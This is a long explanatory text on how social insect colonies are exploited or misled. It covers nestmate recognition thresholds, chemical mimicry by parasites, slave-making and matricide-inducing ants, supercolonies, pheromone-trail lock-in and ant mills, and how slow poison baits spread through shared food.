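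Honeybee guards adjust their acceptance threshold within minutes. In *En garde*, Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008) put sugar syrup outside one hive during an autumn nectar shortage. Foragers from that hive recruited nestmates, which searched the area and tried to rob five hives a few metres away. The team placed 960 bees on the entrance platforms of those five hives, some before the robbing began and the rest from 15 minutes after putting out the syrup. The guards accepted 74% of nestmates before the robbing and 52% afterwards, while their acceptance of outsiders fell from 59% to 30%.

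The average number of guards rose only from 1.9 to 2.3, so most of the change came from each guard becoming stricter. The guards rejected bees from the robbing hive no more often than bees from a hive that was not robbing. The guards may have been unable to tell the two apart, but Couvillon and colleagues think it more likely that they had become stricter with everyone. A considerable drawback was that the guards now turned away almost half of their own nestmates.

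*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. Only 45 of them used his models to make a prediction. About 80% of these found what they predicted, 9% did not, and 11% had mixed results. Reeve co-authored the review, which was not a formal meta-analysis. Most of the tests concerned only one of his six models. The evidence that animals shift their acceptance thresholds is good, but it is weaker for the more complicated cases.

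The model also explains why mimicry works so well. If a parasite smells exactly like a nestmate, its scores have the same distribution as a nestmate's, so no cut-off can separate the two. In the example, lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 would exclude another 20% of both parasites and nestmates. With 10 parasites among 1,000 arrivals, the guards would turn away 198 more nestmates to stop two more parasites.

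### Making the host's odour

Caterpillars of *Phengaris* butterflies, which many papers call *Maculinea*, make chemicals like those of *Myrmica* ants. *The Microbiome of the Maculinea-Myrmica Host-Parasite Interaction* describes how a caterpillar feeds inside flowers for two or three weeks, then drops to the ground and waits for a foraging worker to carry it to her nest. It stays there for 11 months, or 23 if it develops slowly. Some species eat the ants' brood. Others, including *P. rebeli* and *P. alcon*, imitate ant larvae, and the workers feed them directly.

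To know which chemicals a caterpillar makes itself, researchers have to sample it before it meets any ants. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants* reports sampling *P. rebeli* caterpillars within six hours of their leaving the food plant. *Mimetic host shifts in an endangered social parasite of ants* describes sampling them again after six weeks in an ant nest and then after five days alone. In isolation, the chemicals acquired from the ants fade, and the hungry caterpillars release their own secretions. The caterpillars therefore combine an odour they make with one they pick up from their hosts.

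David Nash and colleagues reported in 2008 that *P. alcon* exploited *Myrmica* colonies more easily where its chemistry was more like the ants'. This similarity seems to matter most when ants first adopt a caterpillar. *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly (Phengaris alcon)* describes experiments in which caterpillars that already lived with one ant species survived for several weeks with another, and fewer died than during first adoption.

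A caterpillar gets into the nest by smelling like a member, but it can gain better treatment by imitating a queen. *Variation in Butterfly Larval Acoustics* explains that ants also communicate by sound, mostly over short distances. In 2009, Francesca Barbero and colleagues reported that *P. rebeli* caterpillars and pupae make sounds resembling those of *Myrmica* queens, and that workers respond to them much as they do to a queen's.

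Signals of high rank may override the colony badge in other insects too. In laboratory tests described in *Caste-Dependent Interspecific Tolerance Permits Alien Reproductives to Reproduce Within Host Colonies*, termites killed workers of another species but often tolerated its kings and queens. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, found that workers familiar with queen-laid eggs always accepted foreign eggs from highly fertile queens of their species. They also learned to accept queen-laid eggs from other species. Workers that respond strongly to any fertile queen will rarely neglect their own, but parasites can exploit the same response.

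### Taking the odour, or having almost none

A parasite that copies one odour can be limited to one host. The rove beetle *Sceptobius lativentris* instead takes its odour from whichever ants it touches. It lives with the ant *Liometopum occidentale*, whose colonies contain about a million workers. *Enforced specificity of an entrenched symbiosis* (Wagner, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the beetle climbs onto a worker, grips her antenna in its jaws and rubs its feet over her body and then over its own. Its hydrocarbons come to match hers, and the workers accept it and feed it mouth to mouth. The beetle also eats their eggs and larvae.

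Wagner and colleagues put single beetles and ants together for two hours and found that the beetles usually spent more than half the time grooming the ants. The beetles also groomed dead ants, but not after the researchers washed off all the surface chemicals. The beetles therefore detect ants by the same hydrocarbons that they steal.

The beetle first loses its own odour by shutting down its production of hydrocarbons. This makes it dependent on the ants, because hydrocarbons form the waxy coat without which an insect soon dries out and dies. In the laboratory it also groomed ants whose lineages had separated from its host's up to 95 million years ago, and could join their colonies. In nature it lives with only one species, because it dries out before it can travel far without ants, and ants of another species are likely to attack it before it has acquired their odour.

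Some parasitic ant queens use contact too. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* describes how a queen of this species mounts a host worker and rubs the worker's whole body before entering a colony.

A few insects survive around ants with hardly any odour of their own. Inui, Shimizu-kaya and colleagues (2015), in *Various Chemical Strategies to Deceive Ants in Three Arhopala Species*, compared butterfly caterpillars that feed unharmed on plants defended by ants. *A. dajagaka* closely matched the ants' hydrocarbons. *A. zylda* had none, so the ants may have had no foreign odour to react to. *A. amphimuta* had hydrocarbons that did not match, so ants can tolerate an insect for reasons other than its hydrocarbons.

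Having little odour does not always get an intruder accepted. Day-old honeybees carry few hydrocarbons, and beekeepers and researchers can put them straight into an unrelated hive without trouble. But *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers* reports that guards reject them at the entrance. *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* reports that older bees also face less rejection when placed directly in a foreign hive than when placed at its entrance, even after they have met about 30 residents. Honeybee colonies do most of their checking at the entrance, so an intruder that gets past the guards meets little further resistance.

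### Raising captured workers

Slave-making ants exploit the fact that workers learn their template. Workers of three North American *Temnothorax* species raid the nests of related species in summer and carry off worker brood, and some panic the defenders with false alarm chemicals. The stolen ants mature in the raiders' nest, then forage, tend the brood and do the other work the slave-makers cannot do themselves. *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles* gives an average of about five slave-maker workers per nest, compared with about 50 workers in a free host nest.

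Ants learn their colony's odour early in life, so ants captured young by slave-makers learn the odour of their captors' nest. Their recognition works normally, but it leads them to accept their captors and treat ants from their birth colony as outsiders. The slave-makers therefore don't have to imitate anyone to be accepted.

### Making workers kill their own queen

An invading queen that gets into a nest may still have to remove the resident queen. *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens* describes parasites that do this themselves by stinging, throttling or beheading her. In 2025, Taku Shimada, Keizo Takasuka and colleagues reported that queens of two *Lasius* species instead cause the host workers to kill their own mother.

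The invader first needs the colony's odour. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* reports that researchers housed each invading queen with a few host workers and cocoons, and that after one night she smelled like the colony. She then approached the resident queen and sprayed her with abdominal fluid.

One *L. orientalis* queen sprayed an *L. flavus* queen about 15 times over 20 hours. The workers gradually became aggressive towards their mother and killed her after four days. Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports that an *L. umbratus* queen needed only two sprays to make *L. japonicus* workers kill their mother within half a day. In both cases, the workers then accepted the invader, who began laying eggs.

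The resident queen presumably still carried the colony's odour, but a much stronger signal now covered it. The researchers think the fluid is formic acid, which these ants use in defence and recognise as a sign of danger. They have not yet tested whether formic acid alone triggers the attack. The observations come from captive colonies, so we cannot infer from them how often such takeovers succeed in the wild.

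Wasp workers that kill their queen can gain by rearing their own sons and nephews, but *Lasius* workers that do so lose the mother of their future sisters and spend the rest of their lives rearing another species. Takasuka told Science News that, as far as the team knows, this is the first case in which a third party benefits from matricide. The two parasitic species are not close relatives within the genus and seem to have evolved the method separately. In an interview for Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026), Takasuka said that *L. reginae*, a closer relative of *L. umbratus*, throttles the host queen directly.

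Killing the host queen works for these species because they are only temporary parasites. As the host workers die, the invader's daughters replace them. Many other parasitic ants produce few or no workers, and *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography* notes that most of them leave the host queen alive. If they killed her, no new host workers would emerge, and the parasites would have to reproduce quickly before the colony died out.

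### How hosts resist

Hosts can evolve a different odour that a parasite's imitation no longer matches. Nash and colleagues found geographic patterns in surface chemistry that suggested an arms race of this kind between *P. alcon* and the ant *Myrmica rubra*, whose populations differ genetically. They found no such pattern in a second host, *Myrmica ruginodis*, whose populations interbreed freely. Genes arriving from other populations may prevent a local defence from becoming established. Changing the odour is also a poor defence against a parasite like *Sceptobius*, which picks up the new odour.

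Parasites can also interfere with workers' ability to tell nestmates from outsiders. Scharf and colleagues describe a study by Lorenzi of the wasp *Polistes biglumis*, in which colonies rejected more nestmates and accepted more outsiders after a parasitic wasp moved in. Colonies should become stricter in this situation. Shifting a threshold can't produce both changes, so the parasite may have disrupted that ability.

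Long contact can also weaken resistance. In *Exposure to non-nestmate odors changes the odorant receptor profile*, leafcutter ants exposed to another species' hydrocarbons for three days became less aggressive towards that odour. The result for odours from other colonies of their own species was inconclusive. In bumblebees, *Born in an Alien Nest* found that host workers were less aggressive in colonies containing a parasite. The workers may have grown used to a changed odour. Another explanation is that the parasitic female kills the older, more aggressive workers.

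Captured workers sometimes rebel. *Enslaved ants* reports laboratory studies in which enslaved *Temnothorax* workers destroyed up to two-thirds of the slave-makers' female brood. In one early observation, host workers tended the parasite's brood through the pupal stage, then killed every worker that emerged.

A rebel is unlikely to have young of her own, so she gives up little reproduction by rebelling. Her relatives live in other nests, and under Hamilton's rule selection can favour rebellion only if some of them benefit. They might benefit if rebellion leaves the slave-maker nest with fewer raiders and they live close enough for it to raid them. Rebellion would not restore her original colony, and these laboratory figures do not show how much it reduces raiding in the wild.

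### Colonies that accept millions of distant relatives

Recognition can also become so broad that it no longer separates families. In the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, workers from nests hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart may treat each other as nestmates. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* describes these supercolonies, which have many queens and whose nests exchange ants freely. They form mainly where people have introduced the species. *Inferring polydomy* cites the suggestion that introduced populations lost much of their variation in recognition chemicals. If nests no longer smell different, the ants have no reason to attack each other as outsiders.

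A supercolony can grow using the workers and food that ordinary colonies lose in fights with their neighbours, which helps Argentine ants displace native species. But a worker no longer directs her help mainly to close relatives. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* found that relatedness between nestmates ranged from 0.29 to 0.86 in that species' native range and was indistinguishable from zero in the introduced range. Nestmates in the introduced range may still be genetically similar, because relatedness measures their similarity relative to the rest of the population.

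Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation should decay under these conditions. A queen whose larvae were more likely to become queens, and less likely to become workers, would leave more descendants by relying on other queens' workers. Because ants move between nests, her own nest would not fail as a result, so selection would not remove her line that way. Sterile workers cannot cheat by laying eggs, but they could slowly become worse at their jobs, because selection cannot act on their genes when they are unrelated to the queens they help.

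The *Nylanderia* paper gives two reasons to think supercolonies may be evolutionary dead ends. No known ant species consists only of supercolonies, and the species that form them are scattered across the ant family tree. We would expect this pattern if supercolonies arose repeatedly but died out or broke up before giving rise to new species. This evidence is indirect, and the introduced populations are probably too young to have decayed much yet.

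The prediction also depends on which ants compete with each other. Imagine two supercolonies of equal size whose ants, for simplicity, carry one copy of each gene. A helpful variant is present in 60% of the ants in one and 20% in the other, averaging 40% overall. Three-quarters of carriers live in the first supercolony, so a carrier's nestmate has a 50% chance of carrying the variant (3/4 × 60% + 1/4 × 20%). That chance is 10 percentage points above the average, and the carrier's own is 60 points above it. Relatedness is therefore 10/60, or 1/6, but it would be zero if measured within either supercolony alone.

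If the two supercolonies compete, selection can therefore still favour helpful workers. For example, *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* reports two supercolonies in South Africa's Western Cape, with different hydrocarbons and a boundary at Elim. But very few supercolonies compete with each other, while enormous numbers of queens compete inside each one. A supercolony that eliminated its last rival would lose the competition that favours helpful workers.

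## How pheromone trails trap and mislead colonies

A colony can go badly wrong even when no member is cheating and no parasite has got in. Many ants find their way by trail pheromone, a chemical that an ant lays on the ground on her way home from food. Other ants follow her trail to the food and add pheromone of their own, so the busiest route becomes the most attractive. This positive feedback lets thousands of ants settle on one route without a leader, but it can also commit them to a bad route, and any animal that produces the right chemicals can redirect them. AI copies that rely on each other's messages might make similar mistakes even if they all have the same interests.

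### How a small lead becomes a fixed choice

Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, worked with colonies that could reach food by a bridge with two branches. The ants used both branches about equally at first, but the colony eventually settled on one. If A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, the chance that the next ant takes branch A is

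P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

The constant k sets how much pheromone it takes to sway the ants, and the exponent n sets how strongly they favour the better-marked branch. An n of about 2 reproduced the results on the bridge, while an experiment in a corridor gave 4. The example below uses n = 2 and k = 20, one of the combinations simulated in *The Trail Less Traveled*.

Suppose each ant leaves one mark on the branch she takes, and seven of the first ten ants take A. Ants choosing at random would split at least this unevenly about one time in three. The next ant takes A with probability 27² / (27² + 23²), or 58%. The table shows what follows if later ants divide exactly as the formula predicts and the marks don't fade.

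| Ants so far | Marks on A | Marks on B | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 58% |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 62% |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 70% |
| 200 | 141 | 59 | 81% |
| 500 | 406 | 94 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 887 | 113 | 98% |

Real ants' choices vary randomly around these averages, so B sometimes overtakes A early on, but a reversal becomes very unlikely once the gap is wide. The colony settles on one branch only because n is greater than 1. If n were 1, the chance of choosing A after the first ten ants would be 27/50, or 54%, and on average it would stay there.

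A branch can gain its early lead for reasons unrelated to the food. Ants tend to walk along walls, for instance, so a small wall beside one branch can attract the first few ants, whose trail then draws more.

The formula describes how a whole colony divides at a fork, and individual ants turn out to follow a milder rule. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed colonies exploring an empty arena and recorded about 600,000 short movements. They could not see the pheromone, so they assumed that the amount at each spot was proportional to the number of ants that had already passed. If L and R are the amounts just ahead of an ant on her left and right, she turned towards the stronger side by an average of roughly

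35° × (L − R) / (L + R)

An ant with 60% of the pheromone on her left therefore turns left by about 7°. This proportional response seems to conflict with an exponent of 2.

Perna and colleagues resolved the conflict by allowing for the randomness in the ants' movements. An ant takes many steps before she reaches a fork, and her slight bias toward the side with more pheromone adds up while her random turns partly cancel out. Most of the colony can therefore end up on that side even though each ant's turns are only slightly biased. With one plausible amount of randomness, a side with 60% of the pheromone would attract 71% of the ants, and a side with 80% would attract 96%.

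In simulations of a bridge, ants that followed the proportional rule settled into a split of about 70% to 30% between the two branches, a weaker preference than if nearly all had chosen one. However, the split depended on the size of the bridge and the amount of randomness, and the simulated ants did not follow edges as real ants do.

Ants could limit the feedback by marking less on trails that are already strong, but they don't seem to. Perna and colleagues cite an experiment on a narrow bridge in which 31% of Argentine ants heading for food laid marks after 10 minutes and 26% after 20 minutes, but the difference was not significant.

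### Staying with the poorer food

Settling on one of two equally good routes does little harm. The cost comes when something better appears after the colony has settled.

Suppose a steady stream of ants keeps about 200 pheromone marks on the route to a poor food source, with old marks fading as fast as ants add new ones. A richer source then appears along an unmarked branch. The first ant to reach the fork has a 0.8% chance of taking the new branch (20² / (20² + 220²)). Even if ants that visit the richer source leave twice as much pheromone, the formula predicts that the new branch will never get more than about 1.3% of the traffic.

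If the marks faded ten times as fast, the old route would hold only about 20 of them. The first ant would then have a 20% chance of taking the new branch, and the colony would eventually send about 84% of its traffic to the better food. But a colony that uses fast-fading marks also soon loses a good trail when few ants are walking it.

Real colonies do get stuck like this. In 1990, Beckers, Deneubourg and others reported that colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, failed to switch to a richer sugar solution once they had built a trail to a weaker one, while colonies of the pavement ant, *Tetramorium caespitum*, did switch. A pavement ant that finds food can lead a group of nestmates to it herself, so she depends less on her trail's strength relative to the old one.

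Other species use more varied marks. The big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, seems to use a weak, long-lasting pheromone when exploring and a stronger, shorter-lived one after finding food. Pharaoh's ants put a repellent mark at a fork to steer nestmates away from a branch with no food. Both methods help a colony stop using a route, whereas an attractive mark alone can do this only by fading.

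### Ants that walk in circles

Army ants are effectively blind and depend heavily on trails. If a trail closes on itself, the ants can follow one another around it for hours, which biologists call an ant mill. According to Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015), nothing can break the cycle and the ants march until they die of exhaustion. However, the mill it gives as an example, which the American naturalist William Beebe saw in British Guiana, ended differently.

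The colony had made its nest, a mass of living ants, beside an outhouse at Beebe's research station. He and his companions killed about three-quarters of the ants with chemicals. The survivors still raided a wasps' nest that afternoon, but late that night they were wandering with no apparent direction. At six the next morning, Beebe found a column hurrying towards the river. He traced it through undergrowth and a hollow log, down to the beach and back to the outhouse, where its two ends met.

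The loop was 1,200 feet (about 365 metres) round and in many places six ants wide. Most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as they would when moving to a new nest. Beetles and flies that live with army ants circled with them. The ants moved at 2 to 2¾ inches a second, so a lap should have taken one and a half to two hours, though Beebe put it at two and a half. Heavy rain almost erased the column for an hour at noon, but the ants closed the loop again when the sun came out.

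The ants were still circling at midnight. By the second morning the column had slowed and many had dropped their loads. Eventually only a single line was left. Then one exhausted ant strayed along the beach, several others followed her, and what remained of the colony gradually moved into the jungle. Beebe did not know whether it survived.

The choice formula may explain why the loop held for so long and then broke, although it was fitted to other species, so the figures here are only illustrative. If the loop carries 200 marks and a straying ant leaves one, the next ant has a 0.9% chance of following her. If the loop has faded to five marks, the chance is 41%. A mill could therefore end once too few ants are left to keep the loop well marked, without any ant detecting the mistake.

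In *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, Schneirla (1944), a psychologist who studied army ants, described another mill in the open, on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. He also discussed a case that Wheeler had seen in the laboratory, and he compared the ants with caterpillars and fish that move in circles. He called the case "unique" in his title, which suggests that mills were unusual in natural conditions. Three cases show that mills occur, but they are too few to estimate how often mills kill the ants in them.

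In Beebe's case, the mill formed after people had destroyed most of the colony and broken up its nest. The survivors' trails no longer had a nest to lead from, and one trail met another. After that, each ant only had to follow the ant in front to keep the loop going. This rule usually keeps a column together in thick forest, and it serves every member equally well. The ants in the loop had no conflict of interest, and most of them were still carrying the colony's young. A colony of clones following the same rule would be just as likely to get trapped, so higher relatedness offers no protection.

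### Using another colony's trail

Any animal that can detect a trail can follow it. The Mediterranean ant *Camponotus lateralis* follows trails laid by another ant, *Crematogaster scutellaris*, to that ant's food. In Central America, *Cephalotes maculatus* does the same with the trails of *Azteca trigona*. In both cases, the followers share food that the trail-laying ants found.

An outsider that can also lay trails has much more control. Regnier and Wilson (1971), in *Chemical communication and 'propaganda' in slave-maker ants*, showed this with raiding ants of the *Formica sanguinea* group, whose scouts normally lay a trail from a target nest back to their own. They painted an extract from the bodies of ten raiders on the soil, from the nest entrance to a point about a metre away. Workers followed the line to its end and milled about. When Regnier and Wilson put part of a colony of the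 raiders' usual victims at the end of the line, the workers launched a full raid.

Artificial trails could also stop a raid from reaching its target. Workers of *F. subintegra* that were already attacking a colony followed an artificial trail away from it for a metre or more. The raiders' response to a trail did not depend on whether a nestmate had made it or whether it led to anything useful. Workers following a false trail are still acting on an instinct to benefit their colony.

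### Raising a false alarm

Ants also use chemicals to warn one another of danger, and slave-makers exploit this. A *F. subintegra* worker has an enlarged Dufour's gland in her abdomen that holds about 700 micrograms of three related chemicals, roughly a tenth of her body weight. Regnier and Wilson found these chemicals on *F. subsericea* defenders collected during three raids. On average, each defender had received at least as much as all the volatile chemicals in her own glands.

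The chemicals released in a raid alarm both sides, but they draw the attackers together and scatter the defenders. In the laboratory, *F. pergandei*, another slave-maker, rushed towards a stick with a crushed gland on it, and several ants attacked it. They stayed excited for more than half an hour. *F. subsericea* defenders were also highly alarmed, but they scattered. The signal lasts longer than most ants' alarm signals because the chemicals evaporate slowly.

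Regnier and Wilson called these chemicals "propaganda substances". Their tests show that the chemicals cause alarm and that raiders spray them on defenders. They did not stage raids without the spray, so we can't tell how much of the raiders' success depends on it. The chemicals are also weapons, since droplets applied directly to *F. subsericea* workers briefly disoriented them.

Other parasites instead make host workers attack each other. The queen of *Leptothorax kutteri*, an ant that has no workers of its own, defends herself against hostile host workers with a secretion from the same gland, which apparently overrides nestmate recognition. The slave-maker *Harpagoxenus sublaevis* has a secretion with the same effect. Lenoir (2001) reports that social parasites also use chemicals that appease or repel their hosts. A young parasite queen stops making these chemicals once she has taken over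 a colony and no longer needs them.

A host colony whose workers ignored alarm signals would avoid false alarms but respond poorly to real attacks. Imitating an alarm also takes less precision than imitating a colony's odour, because the same alarm chemical can work on many colonies.

### Drowning out the trail

People have tried to control Argentine ants by spreading so much trail pheromone that the ants can't find their own trails. The turning rule that Perna and colleagues measured suggests why this might work. Suppose an ant has 100 units of pheromone on her left and none on her right, and turns left by an average of 35°. If someone adds 450 units to each side, the difference is still 100 but the total is now 1,000, so she turns left by an average of only 3.5°.

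The main active chemical in Argentine ants' trails is (Z)-9-hexadecenal. Alone, it is only about one two-hundredth as active as an extract of the ants' abdomens containing the same amount of the chemical, so a synthetic version may be needed in large quantities.

In 2008, David Suckling and colleagues reported trials in small outdoor plots in Hawaii, where they spread sand coated with wax and synthetic trail pheromone. Fewer ants reached food in the treated plots on the day of treatment, and foraging remained lower for about two days. The team concluded that the pheromone would have to last much longer to affect whole nests. Poisoned food that ants carry home can kill them, but disrupting a trail does not, and the ants can rebuild it once the synthetic pheromone fades.

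## How poison baits spread through shared food

Poison bait can kill a queen who never leaves her nest, because she eats what her workers give her. Foragers carry the bait home and feed it to nestmates, who pass it on. Like workers that follow a false trail, workers that share bait are doing something that normally helps the colony.

### From the forager to the queen

An ant stores liquid food in her crop, a pouch in front of the stomach, and can bring it up to feed another ant. Greenwald, Segre and Feinerman (2015), in *Ant trophallactic networks*, tracked this food sharing in a starved carpenter ant colony of one queen and 50 workers. They glued a tiny barcode to each ant and supplied sugar water containing a fluorescent dye. On each visit to the nest, a forager gave away about half of what she was carrying, and over the experiment she exchanged food with about 31 nestmates. Some ants that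 never left the nest also passed on large amounts. The food spread through the colony in less than an hour.

Greenwald, Baltiansky and Feinerman (2018) found that a feed from a forager fills an average of 14% of the free space in the recipient's crop, however full the forager is (*Individual crop loads provide local control for collective food intake*). An ant with an empty crop would be about half full after five feeds (1 − 0.86⁵ = 53%), possibly from several foragers. Hungry ants receive the most. *Social interactions among ants are impacted by food availability and group size* notes that food spreads faster the longer a colony has starved.

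Most of these feedings are between workers, but some of the food goes on to the larvae and the queen. What workers eat can affect the larvae. *Oral transfer of chemical cues, growth proteins and hormones in social insects* reports that when researchers added a growth hormone to the food of carpenter ant workers, the larvae those workers reared were twice as likely to complete metamorphosis. *Worker reproduction of the invasive yellow crazy ant Anoplolepis gracilipes* reports that queens of that species get at least 89% of their diet by mouth-to-mouth feeding. In healthy weaver ant colonies, workers fed the queen about 97 times in nine hours of observation, according to *A cuckoo-like parasitic moth leads African weaver ant colonies to their ruin*.

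### Why the poison must act slowly

Suppose a forager brings home a dose D. In each round of feeding, every ant carrying poison gives half of it to an ant that has none. Argentine ants do share about half the contents of a crop with a single recipient, as Hooper-Bui, Kwok and colleagues (2015) found in *Insecticide Transfer Efficiency and Lethal Load in Argentine Ants*. After n rounds, 2ⁿ ants carry D/2ⁿ each. If L is the lethal dose, t is the length of a round and T is the time before carriers become too ill to share, then

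ants killed by one load ≈ the smaller of 2^(T/t) and D/L

*Controlling invasive Argentine ants, Linepithema humile, in conservation areas* reports an experiment in which the insecticide fipronil spread by contact rather than through shared food. A single sprayed ant carried about 78 nanograms and killed an average of 307 out of 500 nestmates, which suggests a lethal dose of about 0.25 nanograms.

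| Rounds of feeding | Ants carrying poison | Nanograms each | Lethal doses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 78 | 312 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.8 | 39 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

The carpenter ants went about four minutes between feeds, so eight rounds would take roughly half an hour. A ninth round would dilute the poison below the lethal dose, and no ants would die. A poison that disabled its carriers after 12 minutes would reach only eight ants, each with 39 times the lethal dose. Real ants would spread the poison less efficiently, because they also feed nestmates that already have some.

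A fire ant colony can have 100,000 workers, so at 256 deaths per load, killing them all would take about 400 loads. Foragers must therefore stay healthy long enough to make repeated trips and recruit others. In *Distribution of liquid food and bait in colonies of Argentine ant* (1999), sugar water containing fipronil spread less than sugar water without it, apparently because the poison took effect within 24 hours.

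The poison also has to act slowly over a wide range of doses. In the example, the forager starts with 312 lethal doses and the last ants to die receive little more than one. Many poisons act faster at higher doses, so the ants carrying the most would die before sharing it.

Relatedness is not part of this calculation. If ants in a clonal colony share food as readily as other ants do, one contaminated forager can poison them just as easily. The genetic variety that protects honeybee colonies from disease would help against poison only if some workers could survive doses that killed others.

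### Screening poisons for fire ants

Entomologists at the US Department of Agriculture have looked for slow poisons to use against the red imported fire ant, a South American species that spread through the southern United States. Under the 1964 criterion given in *The Development of Toxic Baits* (Williams 1983), a poison should kill fewer than 15% of workers after one day and more than 85% after 14 days, over at least a tenfold range of doses.

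The department tested 5,730 chemicals by feeding them in soybean oil to groups of 20 worker ants. Of these, 86% killed too few ants and 8% killed too fast. Only 30 showed delayed action over a tenfold range or more, and only one, mirex, over a hundredfold range. By contrast, researchers had tested 150 chemicals for pouring directly onto nests, and more than 50 of those had reached the market.

The table shows the percentage of workers that died in Williams's tests. Hydramethylnon is the poison in the bait Amdro, which came into use after mirex.

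| Poison and concentration | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirex, 1% | 0 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Mirex, 0.1% | 1 | 18 | 72 | 100 |
| Hydramethylnon, 1% | 7 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Hydramethylnon, 0.1% | 2 | 8 | 68 | 100 |
| Avermectin B1a, 1% | 65 | 77 | 85 | 97 |

Avermectin fails the test at this strength, because the test measures worker deaths, but it can still end a colony by sterilizing the queen. In whole laboratory colonies, bait oil containing 0.0025% avermectin killed about 30% of the workers in 16 weeks and left the queen permanently sterile.

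### What baits do to whole colonies

Hydramethylnon killed every laboratory colony in Williams's tests, though the weakest bait took up to eight weeks. Each colony had at least 45,000 workers. Mirex was about as effective in an early field trial. In *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies* (1964), Banks, Lofgren and colleagues counted 750 fire ant colonies on 33 observation plots before an aircraft spread mirex bait over the area, and they found one colony eight months later.

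Poison baits killed fire ant colonies but did not eliminate the species. Between 1962 and 1978, the United States treated more than 140 million acres with the bait mirex. Regulators then cancelled its registration after evidence that it persisted in the environment, harmed estuary animals and might cause cancer. *Differential Gene Expression in Red Imported Fire Ant* lists mirex among the failed large-scale attempts to control the ant. New colonies can quickly fill the space a bait clears, as Williams saw within months on plots treated with avermectin.

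Baits can also fail inside the nest. Hooper-Bui and colleagues measured hydramethylnon in Argentine ants and found that dead workers contained more than five times as much, relative to body weight, as dead queens. Surviving queens had about half the concentration of dead ones. The researchers suggest that many-queened colonies like these recover because poisoned workers share less food, which leaves some queens with a dose too small to kill them. In terms of the model, T was too short for every queen to receive a lethal dose.

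Termite baits that prevent the insect from forming a new outer skeleton avoid part of this problem, because the time of death does not depend on the dose. A worker that has eaten the bait stays healthy until it next moults, then dies in the attempt. Earlier baits, including one with hydramethylnon, did not eliminate colonies in field trials. Kakkar, Osbrink and Su (2018), in *Molting site fidelity accounts for colony elimination of the Formosan subterranean termites*, attribute this to workers that ate a lot and died quickly, since termites avoid places where corpses build up.

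Kakkar and colleagues tested noviflumuron, which blocks moulting, on three laboratory termite colonies. They connected six flat chambers with tubes to form a 25-metre route, with the bait at one end and the king, queen and eggs at the other. Workers fed on the bait and later walked back to moult near the king and queen, as healthy workers do. They died there, so no corpses built up at the bait to deter other workers.

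The king and queen moved to another chamber as the bodies piled up. Other workers followed them, tried to moult and died around them too. All three colonies collapsed within 60 days, leaving about 80 soldiers each. The three control colonies stayed healthy.

These were young colonies in a simple arena, but Kakkar and colleagues also cite many field studies in which moult-blocking baits eliminated colonies. *Concentration-Dependent Feeding Deterrence to 20-Hydroxyecdysone for Three Subterranean Termite Species* adds that neighbouring colonies may move into the emptied tunnels and die too. However, *A Preliminary Study on Elimination of Colonies of the Mound Building Termite* says that baits reduce termite populations but only sometimes eliminate colonies, and that most published data come from two genera.

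### Tasting and abandoning the bait

Foragers can refuse food that tastes bad, but this does not protect them from poisons they cannot taste. Zanola, Czaczkes and Josens (2024), in *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, put drops of sugar water beside Argentine ant trails in Buenos Aires. Only 16% of the ants that touched a drop containing bitter quinine drank from it. When the drop contained boric acid, a slow poison, 98% drank, the same as for plain sugar water.

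The ants later collected less of the poison. Zanola and colleagues placed two bridges at least seven metres apart on the same trail, each leading to sugar water, and then replaced the sugar water at one bridge with boric acid bait. Traffic to the bait fell by 43% after three hours and 79% after six, while traffic to the plain sugar water stayed high. Deaths could not explain the drop, since only 7 of 120 ants that drank the bait in a laboratory test died within six hours. Over four days, the ants also began to avoid the main trail for several metres around the bait, and some formed a detour.

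Nobody yet knows how the ants connected the harm with the place. They may have felt ill and avoided the place where they had last fed, and perhaps marked the route to discourage others. The team used more boric acid than experts recommend, partly to make the ants abandon the bait sooner. Ants might therefore keep using a weaker bait for longer.

When ants abandon a bait, they limit how much more poison enters the nest, but they cannot remove what foragers have already shared. In the carpenter ant experiment, food spread through a small colony in less than an hour, well before the Argentine ants began to avoid the bait. Zanola and colleagues did not measure how many colonies survived. They advise pest controllers to get as much bait as possible into nests within the first two hours, perhaps using synthetic trail pheromone. They also note that controllers may overestimate how many ants they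 have killed when traffic near a bait falls.

### Learning from damage to the fungus

Learned rejection is better studied in leafcutter ants, which learn to avoid leaves that harm the fungus they grow for food. Arenas and Roces (2017), in *Avoidance of plants unsuitable for the symbiotic fungus in leaf-cutting ants*, gave colonies privet leaves containing a fungicide that the ants could not detect. The ants accepted the leaves at first. The next day, given a choice between untreated privet and rose, they chose privet 7% of the time, down from 43%.

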